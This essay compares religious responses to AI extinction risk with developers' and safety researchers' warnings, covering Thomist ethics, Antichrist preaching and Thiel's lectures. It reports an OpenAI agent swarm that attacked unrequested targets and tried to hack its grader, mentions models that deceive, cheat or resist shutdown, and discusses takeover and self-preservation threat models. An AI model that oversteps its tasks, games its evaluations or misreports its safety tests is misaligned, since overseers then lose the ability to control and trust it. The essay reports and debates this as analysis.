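The idea of human extinction dates only from the eighteenth century, according to Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas writing for the Journal of the History of Ideas blog. Religious stories about the end of the world are far older, but he argues that an apocalypse gives history a meaningful conclusion, whereas extinction would end meaning itself.

The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "revelation". *AI apocalypse?*, an Associated Press report (Fauria, 2025), explains that ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses gave hope of a new world to people suffering hardship or persecution.

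According to Moynihan, earlier thinkers couldn't take extinction seriously because they assumed every real possibility eventually comes about, an idea philosophers call the principle of plenitude. On this view, a species that died out would return some day. The astronomer Edmond Halley speculated that a comet could destroy every living thing, but he supposed such disasters had happened before and life had come back each time. In the nineteenth century the geologist Charles Lyell still thought the iguanodon might reappear. The theologian Edward Nares wrote with relief, "Here then is no extinction for us." By the late 1850s Lyell had privately accepted that humans could die out like other animals, though he expected more intelligent beings to follow them.

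Moynihan concludes that people had to stop thinking of the universe as sacred before they could worry about losing everything valuable in it. This would explain why Christians who search the Bible for guidance on AI find much about judgement and little about a species dying out by accident. Believers can still fear extinction today if their theology allows that God governs history and might also let humans wipe themselves out.

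### Whether God would let humanity destroy itself

In The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), Joseph Mattera argues that only God has the authority to decide whether the human race continues. He cites Babel, where God intervened when people's collective power threatened his purposes, and the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus says that God will cut short a time of great suffering because otherwise nobody would survive it. The Book of Revelation ends with Christ's victory and a renewed creation, and Mattera infers that machines will not exterminate humanity before then.

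Mattera accepts that people can cause "enormous devastation", such as with nuclear weapons. His argument rules out extinction but does not rule out most other catastrophes, because the verse from Matthew promises only that someone will survive.

N. T. Wright, a New Testament scholar and former Bishop of Durham, also believes that God limits the damage sinful people can do. A podcast listener told him she feared that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence and asked whether her faith was too weak. According to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), Wright compared her fear with the fear of nuclear war in the 1950s and recalled that the great powers had agreed to prevent one. If the comparison holds, God limits the damage at least partly through human decisions. Wright wanted Christians to pray for wise leaders and to refuse to hand over their responsibility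 for the world to AI.

Stefan Riedener, then a philosopher at the University of Zurich, makes the fullest Christian case for acting against extinction in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021). He begins with the argument that effective altruists usually make. If humanity survived for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, 100 million billion people would live in that time. Raising the chance of that future by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a billion lives for certain.

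Christians needn't accept this arithmetic. Riedener reaches a similar conclusion from the theology of Thomas Aquinas, on three grounds:

- **Natural law.** Aquinas held that people can learn part of God's plan from their natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. Any one person may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If people wiped themselves out, they would fail in that duty together, completely and for good.
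- **Pride.** For Aquinas the gravest sin is to claim powers that belong to God, such as the power over life and death. A species that died because it couldn't control its own technology would have badly overestimated its mastery. It would also have prevented an enormous number of future lives.
- **Human value.** Aquinas taught that humans are the only physical creatures made in God's image, because only they can know him. Without them, creation would lose its most valuable part.

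Riedener answers the appeal to providence by pointing out that Christians still check their brakes even if they believe that every road accident accords with God's will. Trust in God can console them, but it doesn't determine how much care they should take. He adds that a God who has permitted all the misery in history might permit extinction too. God's promise after the Flood rules out only another destruction of all life by water. Revelation also describes nations gathering for battle just before the earth disappears. Mattera gives more weight to the new creation that follows, so the two men disagree partly about which part of Revelation should guide people now.

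Riedener thinks good intentions don't remove the duty either. Aquinas allowed people to cause harm they foresee but don't intend, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. The harm must be in proportion to the good they seek, and there must be no safer way to achieve it. Riedener compares present behaviour to speeding over a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time.

He therefore groups preventing extinction with the duty not to kill rather than with charity. A Christian can't make up for neglecting it by giving more to the poor. This is stricter than the position of effective altruists, who weigh one good cause against another. It is also stricter about methods, since a Christian may not kill, lie or steal to reduce the risk.

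Riedener's argument is persuasive for precautions such as research and international cooperation, which would sacrifice little of what the technology promises. It gives less support to a long ban on superintelligence, which could delay cures for disease. Aquinas's test of proportion would therefore apply to the ban as well, and people who disagreed about the size of the danger would disagree about whether the ban passed.

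The argument also may not apply to extinction caused by AI. Riedener limits it to cases in which humanity dies out before another intelligence replaces it, and a superintelligence that killed everyone might carry on without them. He leaves open whether the universe would then lose its most valuable part or gain "a more perfect form of reason". The Vatican's 2025 note supplies a Catholic answer. It denies that AI can think at all, and on that view a machine could outlive humanity but couldn't succeed it as an image of God.

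Catholics have begun to build on such arguments. *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* uses scripture and the early Church Fathers to argue for "eschatological cooperation". It expresses the hope that Christian imagination can make people feel a moral connection with their descendants, and so accept sacrifices for them.

### AI in end-times preaching

Preachers who specialise in prophecy usually give AI a smaller part than safety researchers do. Many American evangelicals expect a world ruler called the Antichrist to appear, followed by a period of great suffering and then Christ's return. Much of this belief comes from dispensationalism, a system that divides history into distinct periods of God's dealings with humanity. Wright called the identity of the Antichrist "a very American question" and said Britain had almost no such speculation.

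Greg Laurie, an evangelical pastor in California, is one of the more careful preachers on the subject. In *Is AI the Antichrist?*, Laurie (2026) says it is not, because he expects the Antichrist to be a literal man, but he thinks AI could well play a part. He finds the speaking image of the beast in Revelation, which the Vatican's note also mentions, less far-fetched now that robots and AI exist.

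Laurie is more worried that people who seek wisdom and companionship from a machine are already putting it in God's place. He says "Antichrist" can mean "instead of Christ". He uses AI himself and calls it a great tool.

Others go further. The Texas pastor Jimmy Evans said that when AI reached the market it was "announcing the arrival of the Antichrist", according to The Western Journal's *Artificial Intelligence, the Antichrist and the End Times*. *The Christian View of AI*, from the evangelical ministry Leading The Way, warns that a religion designed by AI, with its own "Bible", could prepare people to accept the Antichrist. Endtime Ministries published *Oxford Scholar Warns of AI's Spiritual and Societal Risks*, about the mathematician John Lennox's warning of manipulation, surveillance and totalitarian control, as prophecy news.

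In most of these accounts AI is the tool of a human tyrant, so the danger is a form of misuse, and the preachers say little about a system that escapes its makers. Their advice is mainly personal: believers should refuse to be deceived, because they believe no law can prevent an event that God has foretold. A study guide from Cornerstone Chapel (2025) links AI to "the future deception that is to come" and then tells members not to fear, because they know their Saviour wins.

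Using this imagery to win Christian support for AI safety may put some Christians off. When a contributor to an effective altruism forum posted *A website you can share with Christians to get them on board*, one reader, who grew up evangelical and is now Catholic, said that such an introduction would have made them less likely to take the risk seriously. The reader added that a chatbot that claims to be Jesus is no more convincing than a person who makes the same claim.

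### Peter Thiel's lectures

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, uses the same biblical figure, the Antichrist, against people who warn about AI. He gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in autumn 2025, and recordings soon reached the press. In the first, on 15 September, he said the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", as SpaceDaily reported. His examples were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the second lecture, he called them and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Reason (2025).

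In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview from October 2024, Thiel said that nuclear weapons and AI have apocalyptic potential and that people should take it seriously. He argues that frightened people will want an authority strong enough to control dangerous technology everywhere, which would be a world government. A ruler who offered "peace and safety", a phrase the apostle Paul uses just before predicting sudden destruction, could then take it over. Arc, a magazine about religion and politics, reports that Thiel described the choice between one world and none as a choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon.

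According to the summary *EA as Antichrist*, Thiel fears that such a state would stop progress, and he regards AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. In his view, slowing AI down would therefore help bring about the world he fears. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, writes that safety researchers are the Antichrist's "unwitting infantry" in Thiel's account.

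Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026. He and Sam Wolfe have also written two essays for First Things, a conservative religious magazine. The essays draw on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov in which the Antichrist is an admired humanitarian. Thiel has reportedly extended the argument to Pope Leo, whose support for AI regulation would, on this view, make him another unwitting helper of the Antichrist.

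Part of this is a reasonable worry about concentrated power, which Dean Ball raised against the Statement on Superintelligence without mentioning the Bible. The argument is weak where it moves from international control to world government. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty while remaining rivals. An AI treaty might need more intrusive inspections, but its opponents would have to show that inspectors would end up ruling the countries they inspect.

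Joe Lonsdale, an investor and friend of Thiel, defends him from a Jewish point of view. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, he writes that the Hebrew prophets saw empires that tried to rule the whole earth as violations of divine order. *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a commentary in the evangelical magazine WORLD, finds that Thiel's thinking suits an "age of apocalyptic fears", with AI as "the monster of the moment".

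Other Christians were less impressed. Thiel says he is interested in the Antichrist mainly because nobody else talks about him. The theologian Douglas Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls that justification odd and untrue, and Laurie and Evans do both talk about the Antichrist. The katechon is the mysterious restrainer who holds back lawlessness in one of the New Testament letters. Wright, who has met Thiel, said that a lecture he gave on the subject in Oxford drew much less interest than it would have in America.

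Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles anyone who would regulate Thiel's own businesses, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't refute Thiel's argument. Lichtenberg's more serious objection is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed.

The end of Solovyov's story also fits poorly with Thiel's use of it. The Antichrist wins over most Christians by offering each church what it has always wanted. An old monk then asks him what he believes about Christ, and the Antichrist can't answer. That failure exposes him, rather than his talk of peace, which could also come from a saint. A pope who proclaims Christ and asks for AI regulation is therefore a poor candidate for the Antichrist by Solovyov's test.

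### Who gets called a doomer

In November 2025 Pope Leo wrote on X that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, and he asked people who build AI to make moral discernment part of their work. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent accelerationist, replied with a mocking meme, then deleted it after a backlash. Leo had not mentioned extinction or asked anyone to stop building AI, so Andreessen was mocking the idea that developers need moral advice.

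Officials have used "doomer" in a similarly loose way. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", mainly because the leading models were performing about equally well, so no developer was racing ahead to a godlike superintelligence. This was fair evidence against one forecast, that a single system would improve so fast that it left the rest behind. It had little bearing on misuse or on whether developers could control their models. The agents that later broke into other companies' systems did not need to be far ahead of their rivals to do it.

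The label "doomer" fits some people better than others. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* applies it to Yudkowsky, whom Thiel once funded. Yudkowsky does expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. The label is much less informative about a pastor who wants AI companies to test their products. A politician who calls both men doomers can dismiss the pastor's request by ridiculing Yudkowsky's forecast.

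The best-known religious signers avoid the word "doomer" in their public statements. Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim and the Bishop of Hereford all welcome useful AI, and so reject the attitude the word implies, but they want limits that the White House would consider extreme.

One likely reason is political caution, since Moore wanted to be heard by an administration that used the word as an insult. Another is theological, because doom suggests an outcome that nobody can change and Christians have a duty to hope. A bishop who called himself a doomer would seem to deny his own creed, even if he agreed with Yudkowsky about AI.

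### Whether fear of AI is a religion

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, made the best-known comparison between AI and apocalyptic religion, in a 2008 article and a 2010 book. He was writing about hopes for AI. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, he described two futurists, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected robots and AI to create a paradise after a period of upheaval. Many Jewish and Christian texts about the end times follow the same sequence. Geraci told Fauria that believers also expected "a glorious new body" in God's new world. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. When Fauria asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

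Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* likened the movement against AI risk to the apocalyptic cults of earlier centuries. Dylan Baker, the researcher who objected to the developers' outreach to clergy, instead criticized the technology industry's grand visions of AI. He told Fauria that people turn to cults when the future seems frightening, and that he saw little difference in the industry's case except that these believers had billions of dollars.

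Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, told Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion* that people debating AI take comfort in discussing the biggest questions while ignoring how religions have addressed them. She thinks this is partly because they regard prayer and ritual as irrational leftovers from an earlier stage of civilisation. Her criticism doesn't depend on whether forecasts about AI are right.

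The charge that fear of AI is a religion is a weak reason to reject that fear, because a belief can resemble a religious one and still be correct. Preachers, for example, described the real threat of nuclear war in the language of Revelation. The resemblance is also weaker than it looks, since someone who fears extinction expects no judgement, no reward for the faithful and no new world. Moynihan's book *X-Risk* treats the idea of human extinction as a product of Enlightenment science rather than a secular form of religious prophecy. Harper (2021) replies in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of the book, that ideas about extinction have their own dark history. Neither account of the idea's history can settle whether an AI system will escape control.

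Geraci's pattern fits better when people combine the fear with a promise. Some developers warn that AI could kill everyone but also predict that it will defeat most diseases if all goes well, so their predictions include a paradise after the danger. Max Tegmark told Fauria that the heads of the four big American AI companies were like prophets with different versions of one gospel, that AI is so dangerous that only they can be trusted to build it. Geraci noted that such talk is now profitable, since Sam Altman has a financial incentive to say AGI is close.

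A resemblance to religion can still be a reason to check a belief more carefully. A close community with admired leaders may overrate evidence that supports its views, and a forecaster who keeps postponing the end deserves the same questions as a preacher who does so. The best check is whether the belief includes claims that could turn out false. Researchers can test whether a model resists being switched off, or behaves differently when it seems to be under observation. Anyone who puts a probability on extinction is relying on judgement as well as experiments, because researchers can't test it in the same way.

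Religious critics object to worshipping the wrong thing, and they direct this complaint mostly at the people building AI. They don't usually think that calling something a religion discredits it. Crisis Magazine's *The New AI Religion* (2026), a Catholic podcast, discusses Silicon Valley's talk of building a god. The Christian Century's *The price of AI's techno-religious promises* adds that these promises come with sacrifices, and that workers are among those sacrificed. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, a scholar who blogs as religionprof (2026) worries less that AI will rebel than that people will treat what they have made as divine.

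Tegmark makes the same charge from outside the churches. He calls the race for superintelligence a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God", and says the scientific case for Kurzweil's predicted merger of humans and machines is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. This helps him with religious audiences, but it also commits him to a standard of evidence that critics can apply to his own warnings.

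## How the framing compares with that of developers and safety researchers

In 2026, some people building the most capable AI systems warned publicly that they might lose control of those systems. Their warnings overlap with those of religious leaders, and members of both groups now ask for slower development. The two groups differ more on where the danger comes from and why it is wrong to take the risk.

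### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. The statement had 1,171 signers within a day. By late September it had close to 1,400, according to Gina Christian's *Experts* (2026), an article for the Catholic agency OSV News. The signers include Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google. Notebookcheck also found Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, among the signers.

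The signers begin by saying that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. The signers see "a real risk" that AI would then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

Companies, governments and the public may need more time to deal with new dangers and strengthen oversight. But every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical or political tools to slow everyone down together. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

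The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) described the tools as being for use "if it ever becomes necessary". The statement was easy to support because an executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run without contradicting himself. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic endorsed it as a company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Dean Ball among the signers, although Ball had argued against the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

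Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to automate AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

The statement, which Amodei signed, requests a policy but does not mention extinction. Three years earlier, in 2023, he had also signed the one-sentence warning, which named extinction but requested no policy. More than a thousand employees can agree that they may need time without agreeing on what would happen if they didn't get it. The faith leaders' letters also attach their most specific requests to the smaller fears, probably for a similar reason.

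### Warnings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's warnings became more specific during the year. In January Amodei published a 38-page essay that described the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Two of the religious critics, Chebon Kernell and Yaqub Chaudhary, had refused to accept that it was inevitable.

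On 4 June Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing the most advanced work. But they warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up, as National Catholic Register's *Anthropic Urges ‘Pause’ or ‘Slowdown’ of AI Development After Leo’s Encyclical* reported.

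In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers now had to slow down. One reason was recursive self-improvement, which he said was starting across the industry. The other was a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI development platform. By his account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

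His plan has three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

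Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believes researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

Amodei still rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The law he proposes would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

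OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", according to Rediff (2025). This rule applies only to deployment, but a system that escaped during training or testing could do damage before it was deployed.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in his September 2026 essay "An Alien Mind", writing that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution" (quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, 2026). Business Today (2026) reported that he asked for voluntary slowdowns, safety rules that auditors or governments would enforce, and international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, adds that Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years. Fortune (2026) reported on the essay alongside a second OpenAI post, which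 found that people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Google's most detailed account is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They distinguish misuse, misalignment, honest mistakes by AI systems, and "structural" harms, which arise from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault. Their clearest example of a severe harm is one that would "permanently destroy humanity". They leave society, rather than Google, to decide which lesser harms count as severe. Most of the paper is about engineering, such as restricting access to dangerous abilities and using AI systems to help people check other AI systems' work.

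### What two groups of researchers add

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues blame the risk on companies' choice to build agents, which plan and act on their own. Training can give an agent goals that nobody specified, such as preserving itself. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. It could help scientists and could also block an agent's proposed action if the estimated chance of harm were too high. Competition is an obstacle to this plan as well, because developers would have to choose this system while their rivals sold agents that do more.

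Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that nobody can tell from a system's billions of internal numbers what it will want. They compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, but people then invented sweeteners that provide almost none.

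Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could develop goals far from those its makers intended, and that it would kill people by taking the resources they need, even without hating them. They therefore want a worldwide halt to its development. As a last resort, they would have governments bomb a data centre that violated the halt.

### Eleven texts side by side

| Text | Extinction named? | Loss of control named? | Who or what is to blame | What would be lost | Remedy |
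|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Antiqua et Nova*, January 2025 | Yes: the survival of "humanity itself" | Yes: control "may effectively diminish" | People who misuse AI or put it in God's place | Life, dignity, moral responsibility | Accountability at every stage; a ban on using autonomous weapons |
| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | No | Yes: machines "nobody knows how to control" | "Nefarious actors"; builders of such machines | Work; the American way of life | An advisory council |
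| Letter on weapons, April 2026 | No | No | Officials who let machines decide; vague Pentagon policy | Lives taken in error; conscience in war | Human approval of each strike |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | No | Not directly | Desire for power and efficiency; a few companies | Dignity, work, a shared say in the future | Slower development; more people choosing AI's values |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 (joint) | Yes | Yes | Companies that aim to build superintelligence | Jobs, freedom, dignity, possibly every life | A prohibition until two conditions hold |
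| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | Yes | Yes, through misalignment | Misusers, misaligned models, mistakes, harmful interactions | In the worst case, humanity | Restricted access, monitoring, better oversight |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | No, but "potentially catastrophic" | Yes | Nobody in particular | Not spelled out | No deployment without control; study of a slowdown |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No | Yes | Competitive pressure on companies and countries | A "dramatically better future" | Tools for slowing everyone together |
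| Amodei, September 2026 | Warns of "catastrophic damage" | Yes | A commercial race; AI that speeds up its own development | Security, and AI's benefits | Outside evaluators, then national and global coordination |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes, perhaps irreversible | The pursuit of autonomous agents | Human control, possibly human life | AI that explains but does not act |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Methods that nobody understands, and anyone who uses them | Every human life | A worldwide halt |

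Religious leaders avoid the word "extinction", but so do OpenAI and the employees who signed the July statement. The groups differ more clearly on loss of control. Everyone in the table who builds or studies AI systems mentions it, while Leo and the signers of the weapons letter worry more about people who keep control of AI and use it badly.

Developers tend to blame competition, which presents each of them as partly a victim of the others. Leo blames the desire for power that drives the competition. Developers sometimes come close to his view, as Olah did at the Vatican. Amodei has called the companies "the next tier of risk", according to an opinion article by Wagman (2026).

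Amodei nevertheless believes that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He wanted people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Leo's objection to a few people choosing an AI's values leads to a similar conclusion.

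The right remedy depends on the cause. An agreement that binds every competitor might be enough if the problem is competition, but if it is a desire to dominate, some competitors would look for ways to cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that even kind people under no pressure could build a machine that killed everyone.

### Expected deaths and human dignity

Developers also consider what people would lose if nobody built advanced AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Anyone who asks for a delay should explain why it is justified despite the patients who might die during it.

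One way to weigh these losses is by expected deaths, the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they do. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 5% chance that everyone dies comes to 400 million expected deaths.

Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year. A two-year delay would then lead to 40 million deaths. Half a percent of the world's 8 billion people is also 40 million, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Lowering it from 5% to 3% would save 160 million expected lives, four times the number lost to the delay. But if the chance was only 0.4% to begin with, even perfect safety work couldn't make up for the delay.

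If the chance of extinction were instead 0.005%, the expected deaths would fall from 400 million to 400,000, fewer than malaria kills in a year, and by that calculation developers should carry on. An objection based on idolatry would not change, because it holds that giving a machine the trust that belongs to God is wrong even when the machine is harmless.

The same is true of the moral argument in the letter on weapons, that a machine can't grasp the gravity of killing, even if it rarely chooses the wrong target. It is also true of Leo's teaching that a person's worth doesn't depend on what she can achieve or produce. The moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations webinar on the encyclical raised that teaching first, because AI systems will outperform many people at their jobs. The teaching applies to those people whether AI turns out to be dangerous or safe.

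A disaster that killed 400 million people would leave about 95% of humanity to mourn and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave nobody and prevent all future generations. The calculation treats the two as equal, which seems wrong. Counting future people corrects this, but their number is so large that almost any sacrifice by people alive today then looks worthwhile.

Calculating expected lives saved also ignores who bears the risk and who agreed to it. Suppose an air strike on a forbidden data centre would kill 500 workers and lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. That saves 800 expected lives, so the calculation favours the strike. Riedener, the philosopher who applied Aquinas to extinction, would first have to ask whether the attackers intended the deaths and whether any safer means remained.

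The answer also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. One Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, but someone who thought it was 0.4% would reach the opposite conclusion about the two-year delay. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the odds. That is a fair correction, and delay is one choice that might lower the risk, from 5% to 3%, but someone must still decide whether 3% is low enough. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks "very small", but the people who would bear those risks might want a numerical estimate.

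Objections based on dignity apply even when catastrophe is unlikely, but they don't get stronger as it becomes more likely. Someone who relied only on the objection to idolatry would have no reason to stop a project with a 50% chance of killing everyone before one with a 0.005% chance. That objection doesn't help a government decide how much testing is enough, or whether to spend its money on preventing engineered plagues or on regulating chatbots. It also gives little reason to oppose a dangerous machine that nobody worships. Concern for dignity can also count against delaying AI, because it extends to patients who die waiting for a cure.

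Some moral objections that sound absolute depend on how likely the harm is. A rule against gambling with other people's lives would forbid driving if it covered even tiny risks. Anyone who uses it against AI developers therefore needs some idea of how much risk is too much. Riedener's argument allows for this, since Aquinas required the harm to be in proportion to the good.

Safety researchers don't always judge a risk by multiplying its probability by the harm it would cause. Bengio told The Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, a limit that no benefit can outweigh. Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need the calculation, because they consider disaster close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The two ways of thinking can be combined by using dignity to rule out some uses of AI altogether and probability to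 help decide which of the remaining dangers to deal with first.

### How religious writers answered the developers

In September 2026, religious commentators had to decide whether to believe AI executives, whom many of them distrusted. Russell Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, a column for Christianity Today, separated the executives' character from the truth of their warning. According to the subheading, the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are "almost beyond human control", but nobody cares. Moore led the Southern Baptists' policy arm in 2019, when it released a statement on AI that didn't discuss machines people can't stop.

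Moore's distinction is sound, because an arrogant developer can still be right about his own machine. But the subheading makes a somewhat stronger claim than Amodei's essay. His worst forecast was about a more capable swarm in 6 to 12 months, which he thought developers still had time to prevent. The executives' agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, since they follow the same research and compete for the same investors. The Christian broadcaster CBN nevertheless described it as a "rare move of solidarity" in *'Gambling with Our Lives'*, a report reposted by Christian Heritage News (2026).

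The two Catholic experts whom Gina Christian interviewed that month were more willing to trust the developers. Matthew Harvey Sanders runs Longbeard, which makes an AI answer service trained on Church teaching. He called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, said the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgement.

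Green's argument works well for claims about how fast AI is improving, because insiders see unreleased models and internal results, but less well for the remedy, where the companies' own interests are at stake. After Anthropic's June post, Green had expressed his own fear that self-improving AI "could spiral out of control" and produce unfriendly new versions of itself, as quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Catholic Expert Backs Anthropic's Call to Slow Advanced AI Development*. That fear is much closer to the researchers' account than anything in Leo's encyclical.

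Sanders made a more distinctively religious point in OSV News' *Security issues show AI needs greater human oversight, say Catholic experts*. He said the Church offers a "refusal to let responsibility be transferred onto the tool" rather than a technical control. A developer who describes an attack by a swarm of agents can easily make the swarm sound responsible. Sanders would want to know who released the agents and who was supposed to be watching them.

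In the same article, the moral theologian Charles Camosy described a "kind of prisoner's dilemma" among the companies, in which each does better by racing even though all would gain from slowing down together. *Pacing the Frontier* gives nearly the same diagnosis. Sanders's point is compatible with this diagnosis, because a company under pressure is still responsible for what it releases.

All three men have some connection to the AI industry. Sanders sells an AI product, Green attended Anthropic's summit for Christians in March, and Camosy has worked with Anthropic on ethical questions. These connections help them understand the technology but may also make them more sympathetic to Anthropic.

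British Christians with scientific training were more sceptical when Evangelicals Now asked for their views. Gavin Merrifield, who leads the organisation Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that urged caution just as their share prices looked shaky. He also noted that people outside the companies had been urging caution for years. The timing is a reason to doubt the companies' motives but not the warning, since people with no shares to protect had already made it.

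John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought the risk of human extinction "seems overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of malicious people. The Vatican's 2025 note had also put misuse first. David Watts, a biophysicist, argued that superintelligence could replace humanity only by using robots, which depend on electricity. He expected rival superintelligent factions to threaten one another with destruction.

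Neither of Watts's points is very reassuring, because an engineered disease can kill without robots and people might not survive a war between the factions. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, avoided the forecast and went back to the biblical story of Babel, where people used technology to seek fame and security apart from God. His reading applies equally to a company that promises utopia and to one that fails.

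### Present harms and future catastrophe

Critics have long objected that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this case in March 2023, responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the harms are "real and present" and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. The Christian Century makes a religious version of the complaint, describing workers and the environment as sacrifices required by the pursuit of AI's promises.

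The objection combines two claims. One is that attention is limited, so a legislator who spends a year on superintelligence has less time for a bill about children and chatbots. The other is that companies benefit from the distraction, because talk of a frightening future makes their products seem powerful and delays rules for the products they sell now.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the first claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but it doesn't show how parliaments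 divide their time or how foundations divide their money, where more for one cause can mean less for another.

People who worry about catastrophe reply that the two kinds of harm have the same causes. A chatbot trained to win its users' approval can learn to flatter them, and so tell a lonely teenager that a bad idea is good. A more capable system trained the same way might learn to tell its overseers that it had passed a safety test when it had cheated. Competition gives developers a reason to release both systems early, and mandatory outside testing could catch both faults.

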